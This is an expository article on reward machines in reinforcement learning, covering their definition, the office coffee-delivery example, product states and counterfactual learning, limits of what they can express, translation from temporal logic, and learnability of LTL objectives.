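# Reward machines: what changes when a learning agent can see the structure of its reward

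## What is a reward machine, and what does it show that a reward usually hides?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies the reward of a reinforcement-learning agent. It has a fixed set of states and is in one of them at a time. Events in the agent's environment, such as "the agent has picked up coffee" or "the agent has stepped on a decoration", can move it to another state, and it outputs a reward after each step. Because its state changes as events occur, it can reward behaviour that takes several stages, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it.

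In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines as a way for designers to write rewards for multi-stage tasks and for learning algorithms to work directly with the stages and conditions of those tasks. An ordinary reward function gives the algorithm only one number per step.

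Agents often find ways to score well that their designers did not want. In *Reward Machines*, a longer treatment published in a journal in 2022, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write that reward machines in general do not solve this problem, though they may make multi-stage behaviour easier to specify.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the environment is in some state $s$. For a robot in a building, the state might be its cell on the floor plan. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r$. Researchers usually model this loop as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of each next state,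 a reward function $r(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it selects actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A good policy collects a large discounted return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds $0.9^9$, about 0.39, to the return at the start. The same reward on the twentieth step adds about 0.14, so a faster route to the reward has a higher return.

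The Q-value $q(s,a)$ of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. An agent that had the Q-values of the best policy would need nothing more, because it could pick the action with the highest value in every state. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins developed around 1990, estimates those values from experience. After each step it moves its estimate $\tilde q$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a better-informed one:

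$$\tilde q(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',a') - \tilde q(s,a) \right]$$

Suppose that all estimates start at 0, that $\alpha = 0.5$, and that stepping into a certain cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The first time the agent takes that step, its estimate for the step rises to 0.5. On the second trip, the estimate for the move just before it rises from 0 to 0.225 (half of 0.9 times 0.5), and the estimate for the final step rises to 0.75. Value spreads backwards from the reward by about one move per trip, so a reward at the end of a long sequence takes a long time to learn from. Until the agent first reaches the reward, every estimate stays at 0. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates converge on the correct values.

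Q-learning is an off-policy method: it can learn about one way of behaving from experience gathered while behaving in another. Its formula uses the estimated value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next, so the agent can improve its estimates for purposeful behaviour even by acting at random. The basic version stores these estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. In large environments, a neural network such as the deep Q-network replaces the table, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

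### A reward that somebody wrote

In the usual set-up, as described in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent starts out knowing the possible states and actions, but not the environment's dynamics or the reward function. Toro Icarte and colleagues accept that the dynamics may be unknown, since a designer may have no model of the environment, but they question hiding the reward function. Artificial agents have no natural sense of reward, so "someone must program those reward functions", whether for a physical robot or a simulation. That code exists before training begins, but the learning algorithm treats it as a black box, which it can query for the reward in the current situation without seeing the structure the programmer had in mind.

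Hiding the reward function's code from the agent looks more like a habit of the field than a principle. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto write that an agent "often knows quite a bit about how its rewards are computed". They still place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. Letting an agent read its reward function does not let it change the function.

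The argument is strongest when a person wrote the reward as a set of rules. Some designers instead fit a reward function to human judgements, for instance by asking people which of two recorded behaviours they prefer. This function is also code, but the code may contain no stages or conditions worth showing to the agent. Toro Icarte and colleagues regard demonstrations and feedback as useful proxies for a task specification, but point out that, unlike a reward machine, neither specifies the task itself.

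### The definition

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a set of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the environment that the literature also calls events. Write $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ for the set of all subsets of $\mathcal{P}$, so that one element of $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ lists exactly the events that are true at some moment. In the 2020 version, a reward machine is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$ with these parts:

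- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0 \in U$ is the one in which the machine starts.
- $F$ is a finite set of terminal states, separate from $U$, in which the machine stops. It may be empty, for tasks that never end.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ is the state-transition function. From the current machine state and the events now true, it gives the next machine state.
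- $\delta_r : U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$ is the state-reward function. It attaches a whole ordinary reward function to each machine state.

The last part is more general than most tasks require, but it is useful when the reward depends on details that no event captures. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues train a simulated running robot that receives a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap and a small penalty at every step for the force it applies to its joints. The penalty varies continuously with the action, so a finite list of events cannot express it exactly.

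Most examples use a simple reward machine, in which $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ returns a number that depends on the machine state and the current events. Simple reward machines are a special case of general ones.

The machine receives information about the environment only through a labelling function $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$, which returns the events that are true after each step. In a grid, this function may be a lookup table from cells to marks, and on a robot it would be a set of detectors that use sensor data. Suppose the machine is in state $u$, and the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. The labelling function returns the events $\sigma = L(s,a,s')$, the machine moves to $u' = \delta_u(u,\sigma)$, and the agent receives the reward $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$.

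Definitions vary slightly between papers. The original 2018 definition had no terminal states, attached rewards to transitions, and used a labelling function that depended only on the state the agent had reached. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) lets the reward depend on the machine state and the events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) makes it depend on the machine states before and after each transition. The choice has a small practical effect. If rewards depend only on those two states, two events that cause the same transition must give the same reward, so a machine needs separate end states for success and failure.

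### Coffee without breakage

The standard example is an office drawn as a grid, which is 12 cells by 9 in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. It picks up coffee by standing on a coffee cell and mail by standing on the mail cell, and it delivers whatever it carries by standing on the office cell. Some cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. Four more cells, marked A to D, are used for patrol tasks. There are eight events, one for each kind of marked cell, and each is true exactly when the agent stands on a cell of that kind.

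The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. A simple reward machine for this task needs two working states: $u_0$, before the agent has coffee, and $u_1$, after it has coffee. The table lists every move the machine can make.

| Machine state | Events after the step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | neither coffee nor decoration | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | coffee, no decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
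| $u_0$ | decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_1$ | neither office nor decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | end | 0 |

Six rows cover all 256 combinations of the eight events because each row states a logical condition, and any event the condition doesn't mention may occur or not. Mail, for example, appears in none of the rows, so the agent can walk over the mail cell any number of times without changing the machine's state. Breaking a decoration carries no direct penalty, but it ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn the reward of 1.

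### The same cell, paid and unpaid

Now suppose the agent starts in the corridor next to the office. It steps into the office, leaves to find the coffee, comes back to the same corridor cell and steps into the office again.

| Agent's move | Events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor to office | office | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| onward to the coffee cell | coffee | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
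| back to the corridor | none | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| corridor to office | office | $u_1 \to$ end | 1 |

The first and last rows describe the same transition, with the same starting cell, action and arrival cell, but one earns nothing and the other earns 1. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a reward function as Markovian if any two histories that end in the same transition earn the same reward for it. The coffee reward doesn't meet this condition, so it is non-Markovian over cells.

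A learner that sees only cells has a single table entry for "step into the office from the corridor", and that entry rises after some visits and falls after others. Worse, somewhere between the coffee and the office there is likely to be a cell where the agent should head one way before it has coffee and the opposite way afterwards, but a policy over cells has to prescribe the same behaviour in both cases. More training does not help, because the input lacks the information that would separate the two cases.

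The remedy is to let the agent see the machine state as well. Take the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ of environment state and machine state, the product state, as the state of a new decision process. The first visit to the office then begins in $\langle \text{corridor}, u_0 \rangle$ and the second in $\langle \text{corridor}, u_1 \rangle$. They are different states with different entries in the table, and each always pays the same for the same move. Over product states the reward is Markovian. While the machine is in a working state, the transition probabilities are

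$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The machine adds no randomness, because once the environment has moved, only one next machine state is possible. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return in this product process as in the original environment with the machine attached. Every standard algorithm therefore applies without change, and one that finds optimal policies in ordinary decision processes also finds them here. However, the learner needs a larger table. The office has 108 cells, so two working machine states give 216 product states, and the count grows in proportion to the number of stages a task needs.

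Whether a reward is Markovian depends on how the designer describes the environment. If the environment state already included a "carrying coffee" flag, the coffee reward would be Markovian and the machine state would add no information. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) notes that a rich enough state space can absorb any such history, but that finding a good way to enrich it by hand takes considerable cleverness, particularly if it is to stay small. *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides on reward machines by Alechina and Logan, similarly says that a Markovian reward can hardly express a harder office task, with both coffee and mail, without task-specific changes to the environment state. A reward machine gives designers a routine way to make those changes.

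### Four things an agent can receive

The phrase "learning with a reward machine" covers both making the reward Markovian and showing the agent the reward's structure, although the two are distinct. Papers differ in whether they give the agent the reward numbers, the current machine state, the machine itself, or the labelling function.

In the office, an agent that sees only the reward numbers receives zeros until a trip happens to earn a 1, and it can't tell that its earlier stop at the coffee cell was the reason. Such an agent needs its own memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* studies agents with recurrent neural networks, which carry a learned summary of past observations from one step to the next. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent instead reconstructs the unknown reward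 machine from its experience while it learns to act.

Adding the current machine state gives the agent the product state, which is enough to make the reward Markovian. The agent still has very little information, because the learning algorithm treats $u_0$ and $u_1$ as arbitrary tokens, and it has to discover by trial and error that $u_1$ is worth reaching. Alechina and Logan say that the agent cannot "look ahead" in the machine, but does find out that a step of the task is complete when it happens to pick up the mail. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this kind of agent as their experimental baseline because it benefits from the machine's memory without exploiting the rest of its structure.

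With access to the whole machine, meaning all its states, transitions and rewards, the learning program can infer things it could never learn by watching only the current state. Before the agent's first move, the program can work out that getting coffee leads from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and that reaching the office gives a reward of 1 from $u_1$ and 0 from $u_0$. For any real step the agent takes, it can also compute what that step would have earned in every other machine state. If the agent enters the office without coffee, it receives 0, but the program can use the same step to learn how to finish the task once the agent has coffee. One of the main learning algorithms, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), feeds these hypothetical steps to an off-policy learner alongside the real ones.

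An agent does not need to be able to read to use the structure of a reward machine. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' pseudocode, the baseline and CRM take the same inputs, including the machine's transition and reward functions. The baseline evaluates those functions only at the current machine state, while CRM evaluates them at every machine state. The baseline therefore learns as if it had only the current state, even though the program holds the complete machine in memory. So how much of the reward's structure is exposed to the agent depends partly on how the learning rule uses the machine.

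Even the complete machine contains no locations, so it has a transition for "coffee" but doesn't specify which cell the coffee is in. The labelling function provides that link, and *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies access to it as a condition for using a reward machine at all, since without it the agent cannot keep track of the machine state. Access can mean that the agent receives the list of true events after each step, which is all CRM needs because it applies the labelling function only to steps that have occurred. It can also mean that the agent has the function itself and can evaluate it on steps it has never taken. In the office grid, a program with this second kind of access could scan the floor plan for the coffee without moving. The published algorithms take the function as an input but don't use it this way.

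A designer can supply the labelling function and withhold the machine, or withhold both. Supplying it was the norm in early work on inferring machines from experience: according to Toro Icarte and colleagues, all the methods they knew of assumed a correct labelling function. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) drops that assumption. The agent there has neither the machine nor the true labelling function, and works from uncertain sensor observations. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) likewise starts with both unknown, and has only sequences of environment states to infer them from. (A detector that reports the wrong events causes trouble of a different kind, since it can put the machine in a state that does not match what the agent has done.)

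Machine states and labels can also carry information about the environment that has little to do with reward. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of an agent that looks for a cookie in a building with several rooms and sees only the room it is in. When its reward machine is in a certain state, the cookie is in room 1, so an agent that receives the machine state gets a fact its sensors do not currently supply. A labelling function could even provide facts that the sensors never would. This complicates any claim about the benefits of showing an agent its reward. Faster learning in a fully observable grid has to come from the structure of the task, but when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, some of the gain may come from the extra information about the environment.

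An agent with all four still lacks the transition probabilities, so it must act to learn how the environment responds. Sutton and Barto add in the same passage of *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that an agent might know everything about how its environment works and still face a hard learning problem, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

### Visible to the agent, readable by people

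Writers sometimes call a reward in this form transparent. The word can mean that the agent can see the reward's structure or that people can read it, and a reward can have either property without the other.

A designer can write the six-row coffee table, build it into the simulator and pass the agent only the resulting numbers. A colleague can then check the reward line by line, but the agent can't see its structure. Other reward machines are usable by a learning program but too large for people to read. Software can compile a reward machine from a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and Alechina and Logan warn that in the worst case the machine's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. A learning program can loop over thousands of machine states, though this takes computing time. People won't read that many states, so they would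 check the formula instead.

A reward machine that an agent infers can also help people understand the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) distinguishes machines that the user supplies from machines that the agent infers during learning. It argues that inferring the smallest machine consistent with the agent's experience helps people interpret a problem whose reward structure is unclear. Nobody knows that structure at the outset, and the inferred machine is a hypothesis about it.

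In Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2018 version of the coffee machine, the transition that gives the reward has the condition "office", which they explain applies whatever else is true. They also say the machine gives the reward if and only if the agent delivers coffee without breaking a decoration. The two statements agree in the office grid, where no cell is both an office and a decoration. But in a building with a vase on the office threshold, the 2018 machine would reward a delivery that smashed the vase, contradicting the second statement. The 2020 version has the condition "office and no decoration". A reader can find the gap in a minute when the machine is written out, and a learning program with access to the whole machine has the same transition in its data.

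### Where the idea came from

The coffee errand is older than reward machines. Bacchus and colleagues wanted to reward an agent for delivering coffee only if somebody had already asked for it, perhaps within a fixed number of steps. They worked on planning, where the program is given the environment's dynamics at the start and computes a policy without trial and error. In their method, the designer writes the reward as formulas in a temporal logic with operators about the past, such as "previously" and "at some time in the past". An algorithm then adds to each environment state a label that summarises the relevant history, so that the reward depends only on the labelled state.

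In one example from Bacchus and colleagues, two propositions, P and Q, give four environment states. The agent earns a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. Twelve labelled states are enough, with two versions of each state where Q is false and four of each state where Q is true. These labelled states are effectively product states, and Bacchus and colleagues shrink the result with a variant of the standard procedure for minimising finite automata.

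Four years earlier, Singh (1992) had met the same problem in learning, in *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*. A simulated robot in a room of 8 by 8 cells had six tasks: visit A, visit B, visit C, and three sequences such as "A, then B, then C". For the sequences, it received a positive reward only at the end. Because the reward in a given cell depended on which places the robot had already visited, Singh asked readers to imagine a device that detects and remembers the first visit to each goal, and he added one bit of memory per goal to the state. He noted that the mathematics is the same whether the device is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment.

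Singh gave his robot the equivalent of the current machine state but deliberately withheld the equivalent of the machine. The robot received an arbitrary code for the task it faced, made up of six digits with a single 1. Singh explained that a "linguistic" task command could have reduced the discovery of the subtasks to "parsing" the command, so he chose codes without structure. He wanted to find out whether the robot could discover for itself that the long tasks consisted of the short ones, and it did. A set of learning modules, with a further module to switch between them, came to reuse the solution for "visit C" inside "visit A and then C", and learned the sequences faster than a system with a separate module for each task.

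By the mid-2010s several groups had combined these ideas. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a popular approach was to translate a temporal-logic formula into a finite-state machine, reward the agent when the machine reached an accepting state, and run a standard learning algorithm on the combined states of the environment and the machine. This approach used the machine only as memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues had also published a method that used the structure of the formulas directly, breaking a task into subtasks and learning all of them in parallel from the same experience.

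The 2018 paper applied that way of learning to finite-state machines. In most of the earlier work, a designer described a task and software generated a reward for completing it. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead made the machine itself the reward function, so it could give different rewards for different behaviour at different stages. Their algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines, takes the machine as input and learns a separate set of Q-values for each of its states.

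## Which goals can a reward machine express, and which lie beyond it?

A reward machine can give rewards that depend on history. Starting with a task that an ordinary Markovian reward cannot express helps show how much this adds.

### A task no Markovian reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, using only a reward function. One way to define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. Alice then needs a reward function under which all policies in the set are optimal and all others are suboptimal.

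One of their examples has two states, left and right, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, but doesn't mind which goes where. Suppose that Bob keeps passing through both states, and that some Markovian reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Each action must then be a best action on the left, because one of the two optimal policies takes it there. The same holds on the right. But any policy that picks a best action in every state is optimal, so using $a_1$ in both states is also optimal. Alice wanted to rule that out, but a Markovian reward can't do so, because it rewards the choice in each state separately and her goal depends on the combination.

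Such cases are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that all of this is relative to a given set of states. A reward machine adds to those states. For Bob's task, the machine can start in a state that allows either action, then move to one of two memory states depending on what he does first. From then on it gives a reward of 1 for every step that fits the pattern he has begun and ends the episode at the first step that breaks it. (The labelling function takes the action as an input, so "used $a_1$ on the left" can be an event.) Every optimal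 way of behaving now follows one of the two acceptable patterns.

### What memory does not fix

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove limits on what Markovian rewards can express for three families of tasks. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies because an agent seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

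The first family is multi-objective tasks, in which the designer has several rewards and a rule for trading them off. A single Markovian reward can reproduce the rule's ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. That excludes rules such as maximising the lowest return, or maximising one return as long as another reaches a threshold.

For risk-sensitive tasks, they show that if two reward functions order all trajectories in the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by a constant. Therefore, no Markovian reward can turn a return into its logarithm, or into any of the other curved functions economists use to model risk aversion.

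Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly, but except in trivial cases, no single reward does so in every environment.

A reward machine can lift some of these limits. Skalse and Abate explain the multi-objective and risk results partly in terms of memory, since whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. A machine can store that amount if there are few possible values. In their example, the agent chooses between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The expected values are 5 and 5.5, so an ordinary agent gambles. If a machine instead tracks the total and gives its square root as the only reward, at the end of the episode, the safe option is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66, assuming both take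 equally long and there is no discounting. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every conceivable trajectory over a fixed set of states. Skalse and Abate allow that other transformations become possible in a tree-shaped environment, where each state fixes the path that led to it. A machine that remembers the relevant past has a similar effect.

An agent with a reward machine still maximises an expected return. The machine gives each history a score, and a policy is worth the average score of the histories it produces. Suppose a robot has two parcels a day to deliver to two offices, and the designer wants to maximise the average daily deliveries to whichever office receives fewer. Giving both parcels to office A every day rates 0, and so does giving both to office B. Tossing a coin each morning to decide which office gets both parcels rates 1, since each office then averages one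 parcel a day. But whatever scores a machine gives to an A day and a B day, the coin-toss policy scores the average of the two, which can't exceed both. So no reward machine can rank these three policies as the designer does. Similarly, a reward machine can't express a rule such as "deliver as much as possible, but break a vase on at most 1% of days", because the rule puts a condition on all the days together.

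Reward machines mostly can't express modal tasks either, because their input is a list of events that have happened. A designer could add the event "the start is still reachable", but the labelling function would then have to compute this from the environment's dynamics, which are usually unknown.

### Why exactly the regular properties?

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a reward machine can express a reward that depends on history if and only if that dependence is limited to a finite set of regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern built from single symbols by putting one pattern after another, choosing between patterns, and repeating a pattern any number of times.

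A classic result about finite automata determines which goals a reward machine can express. A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. Finite automata can recognize exactly the sets of sequences that regular expressions can describe. A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each step instead of accepting or rejecting the sequence at the end. Its current state is its only record of the past, so if two histories lead to the same state, the same continuation earns the same reward after either of them.

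That is enough for most of what people ask of a robot in an office. A sequence of subtasks is a chain of machine states. Subtasks that can be done in any order need one state for each combination of completed subtasks, so coffee and mail need four (neither, coffee only, mail only, both). The number doubles with each additional subtask, so ten errands in any order need 1,024 states. A patrol through A, B, C and D is a ring of four states that gives a reward for each completed round and has no terminal state. Transitions that branch on an event can express a condition such as "if it's night, stay in the shed until daylight". A prohibition is a transition from every working state to a terminal state, with no reward, like the one for decorations in the coffee task. A reward machine can also count up to a fixed number, with one state per count.

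### From a sentence of logic to a machine

Drawing such machines by hand gets tedious, and a logical formula is often shorter. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, written LTL$_f$, combines events using "and", "or", "not" and operators about time, and it applies to sequences that end. $\Box$ means "at every step from now on" and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later step". With $c$ for coffee, $o$ for office and $d$ for decoration, the coffee errand becomes

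$$\varphi = \Box \neg d \;\wedge\; \Diamond (c \wedge \Diamond o)$$

or "never step on a decoration, and at some point get coffee and then reach the office".

To turn this into an automaton, we ask after every step what the rest of the sequence still has to achieve. Each distinct answer becomes a state. In the office grid, at most one event is true at a time, so the automaton fits in a small table.

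| State | Still to achieve | Coffee | Office | Decoration | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | avoid decorations, get coffee, then reach the office | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | fail | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | avoid decorations, reach the office | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | fail | $q_1$ |
| $q_2$ (accepting) | avoid decorations | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | fail | $q_2$ |
| fail | impossible | fail | fail | fail | fail |

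*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) adds rewards to the automaton with a simple rule. If the formula is worth a reward $r$, the machine gives $r$ on every step that ends in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. With $r = 1$, the step from $q_1$ to $q_2$ correctly earns 1, but so does every step after it. The automaton stays in $q_2$ as long as the agent avoids decorations, so an agent that has delivered one coffee could stand still and collect 1 per step until the episode ends.

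Camacho and colleagues prevent this with a third condition, $\Box(c \to \Box(o \leftrightarrow \mathit{final}))$, which requires that once the agent has coffee, it is in the office at the last step of the sequence and at no other. Any step beyond the delivery now makes the formula false, so every move out of $q_2$ leads to "fail" and the machine gives a reward exactly once. Since neither $q_2$ nor "fail" can lead to further reward, both can become terminal states. This leaves the six-row coffee machine of the previous section. The extra condition is easy to forget, and without it the formula still reads like a correct description of the errand.

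A designer with several formulas, each with its own reward, can run their automata in parallel as one combined machine. Each state of this machine records the current state of every automaton, and the machine's reward is the sum of their rewards. Two automata with four states each give at most 16 combined states.

Camacho and colleagues want reward machines to serve as a common target for many of the languages in which people specify rewards. Software would translate each language into a reward machine, and any algorithm that can use the structure of a reward machine would work for all of them. Researchers would then not have to write a new learning algorithm for each language. Their candidates include regular expressions, several temporal logics about the future or the past, and parts of TLA+ (a language for checking concurrent systems) and Golog (a language for programming agents). They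 think restricted forms of English could in principle be added. A single reward could even mix languages, with one part written as a regular expression and another as a formula.

The languages on the list differ in what they can express. LTL$_f$ can't express every regular property. For example, it can't express "the light is on at every second step", which a reward machine can express by tracking whether a step is odd or even. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces can express all regular properties, though Camacho and colleagues find its syntax less intuitive. A property that isn't regular can't be translated into a reward machine, whatever language it is written in.

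### Counting without a limit

The standard example of a goal no reward machine can express is rewarding a run of A events followed by equally many B events, for runs of any length. Suppose a reward machine with $k$ states could do this. There are $k+1$ histories consisting of 0 to $k$ As, so at least two of them, with $i$ and $j$ As where $i > j$, must leave the machine in the same state. If $i$ Bs then follow each history, the machine must give both the same final reward, but only the first should be rewarded, since the second has fewer As than Bs. So no such machine exists, however large $k$ is.

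The argument assumes that the counts have no upper limit. If episodes last at most 100 steps, each has room for at most 50 As and 50 Bs, and a finite machine can track them with a state for every count. In practice, the main problems with counting are the size of the machine and the work of writing it, so the extensions researchers have proposed should be judged on those two points.

One extension adds a stack, a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the top symbol. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) lets each transition depend on the machine state, the current events and the top symbol, which the transition can replace with a string of new symbols. In the paper's example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and then leave by retracing its path. The machine pushes each move onto the stack as the agent goes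 in, then checks that each move on the way out is the opposite of the one on top, which it removes. These machines can express the deterministic context-free languages, which include all the regular languages as well as patterns such as matching brackets and nested calls in a program.

The memory is now unbounded, and an agent that includes the whole stack in its state needs an enormous table. With four directions and up to ten moves, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore define policies that use only the top $k$ symbols. In the maze, the top symbol is enough to choose the next move on the way back, so the agent needs to distinguish only five cases: four directions and an empty stack. By their test, this loses nothing when all states that agree on the top $k$ symbols have the same value and the same best actions. Running the test requires solving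 the full problem first, with some bound on the stack, so it is more useful for understanding a task than for learning it faster.

In experiments by Varricchione and colleagues, an agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack solved mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, while an agent that saw the full stack solved only the smallest. They also tested counting reward automata, an earlier extension by Bester and colleagues that gives the machine counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, these automata can compute anything a computer program can, so in theory they can express more than a machine with one stack. But they have to encode a stored path as one huge number. The agent that learned from counters in the ordinary way solved only the smallest maze, and Varricchione and colleagues suspect that the slow arithmetic used up the time limit on its episodes. On a task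 that suits counters, repeating C as often as A had appeared, the best counter agent did about as well as the agent that saw only the top of the stack.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language from software verification. A specification in this language describes which sequences of events a program may produce, and a monitor checks the events as the program runs. Specifications can contain variables. To require equal numbers of A and B, for example, a specification can use a variable $n$ that goes up by one with each A and down by one with each B until the sequence is complete. The part of the specification that remains after each event serves as the machine state, and there can be infinitely many such states.

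Variables also make specifications shorter. Suppose the agent must go to C if it has seen A fewer than $M$ times and to D otherwise. An ordinary reward machine needs about $M$ branches for this. By Donnelly and colleagues' count, so does a counting reward automaton, because it can test only whether a counter is zero. The monitoring language needs a single "if" for any $M$. In one experiment, the agent read a number between 1 and 10 at A and later had to visit D that many times. The monitor-based agent learned the task for every number. The counting automata failed above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had defined their events up to 3. They note that this limit was arbitrary and that a designer could raise it by writing out more events.

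Tabular Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps visiting every state, so the guarantee is lost when there are infinitely many monitor states. Donnelly and colleagues therefore kept the number of states finite in their experiments. How the language compares in power with counting reward automata is still an open question.

### Goals that never finish

Everything so far concerns finite histories. The original linear temporal logic describes infinite sequences, but some of its formulas still translate into finite automata. Camacho and colleagues mention "safe" formulas, such as "never go near a zombie", whose violation can be detected from a finite history, and "co-safe" formulas, such as "eventually reach the goal", whose satisfaction can be. A reward machine can represent either kind, but this does not guarantee that an agent can learn them.

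*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines when a learning algorithm can be "probably approximately correct" for an LTL formula. Such an algorithm must, with high probability, return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible, after a number of steps that depends only on the formula, the size of the environment and the precision required. The paper proves that an algorithm can guarantee this in all environments if and only if a fixed number of initial steps always settles whether the formula is true. "Stay upright for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" does not.

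Two tiny environments show why. In both, the agent starts in a state $g$ with two actions. In one environment, $a_1$ leads to the goal with a small probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent in $g$, while $a_2$ leads to a dead end with probability $p$. In the other environment the actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action will certainly reach the goal sooner or later, and one that always takes the wrong action never will. But until the agent has left $g$ once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. The chance of leaving within $N$ steps is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, which is about 0.1% for a thousand steps when $p$ is one in a million. To be right with probability $1-\delta$ in both environments, Yang and colleagues show, an algorithm needs at least

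$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

steps. For $\delta = 0.1$ that is about 1,600 steps if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no number of steps is enough for every case.

Algorithms for discounted rewards do come with such guarantees, and the same example shows how. Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p$ at one in a million. Always taking the right action then has an expected discounted return of about 0.00001, and always taking the wrong one has a return of 0. An agent that guesses wrong never reaches the goal, but it loses so little discounted return that it still counts as nearly optimal. The guarantee therefore applies to discounted return rather than to the goal in the formula.

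The two goals can also rank policies differently when the probabilities are not extreme. Suppose one route delivers the coffee on the tenth step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails, and another always delivers it on the thirtieth. The second is more likely to satisfy the formula, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ its expected return is only 0.05, compared with 0.35 for the first. A discount factor of 0.999 ranks them correctly, at 0.89 and 0.97, but how close to 1 the factor must be depends on the environment's probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this difficulty. If the environment is left unchanged and its probabilities are unknown, no method can translate every formula of linear temporal logic into a discounted reward machine whose optimal policies are also optimal for the formula.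 They also show, independently of Yang and colleagues, that "probably approximately correct" guarantees are impossible for plain safety and reachability goals.

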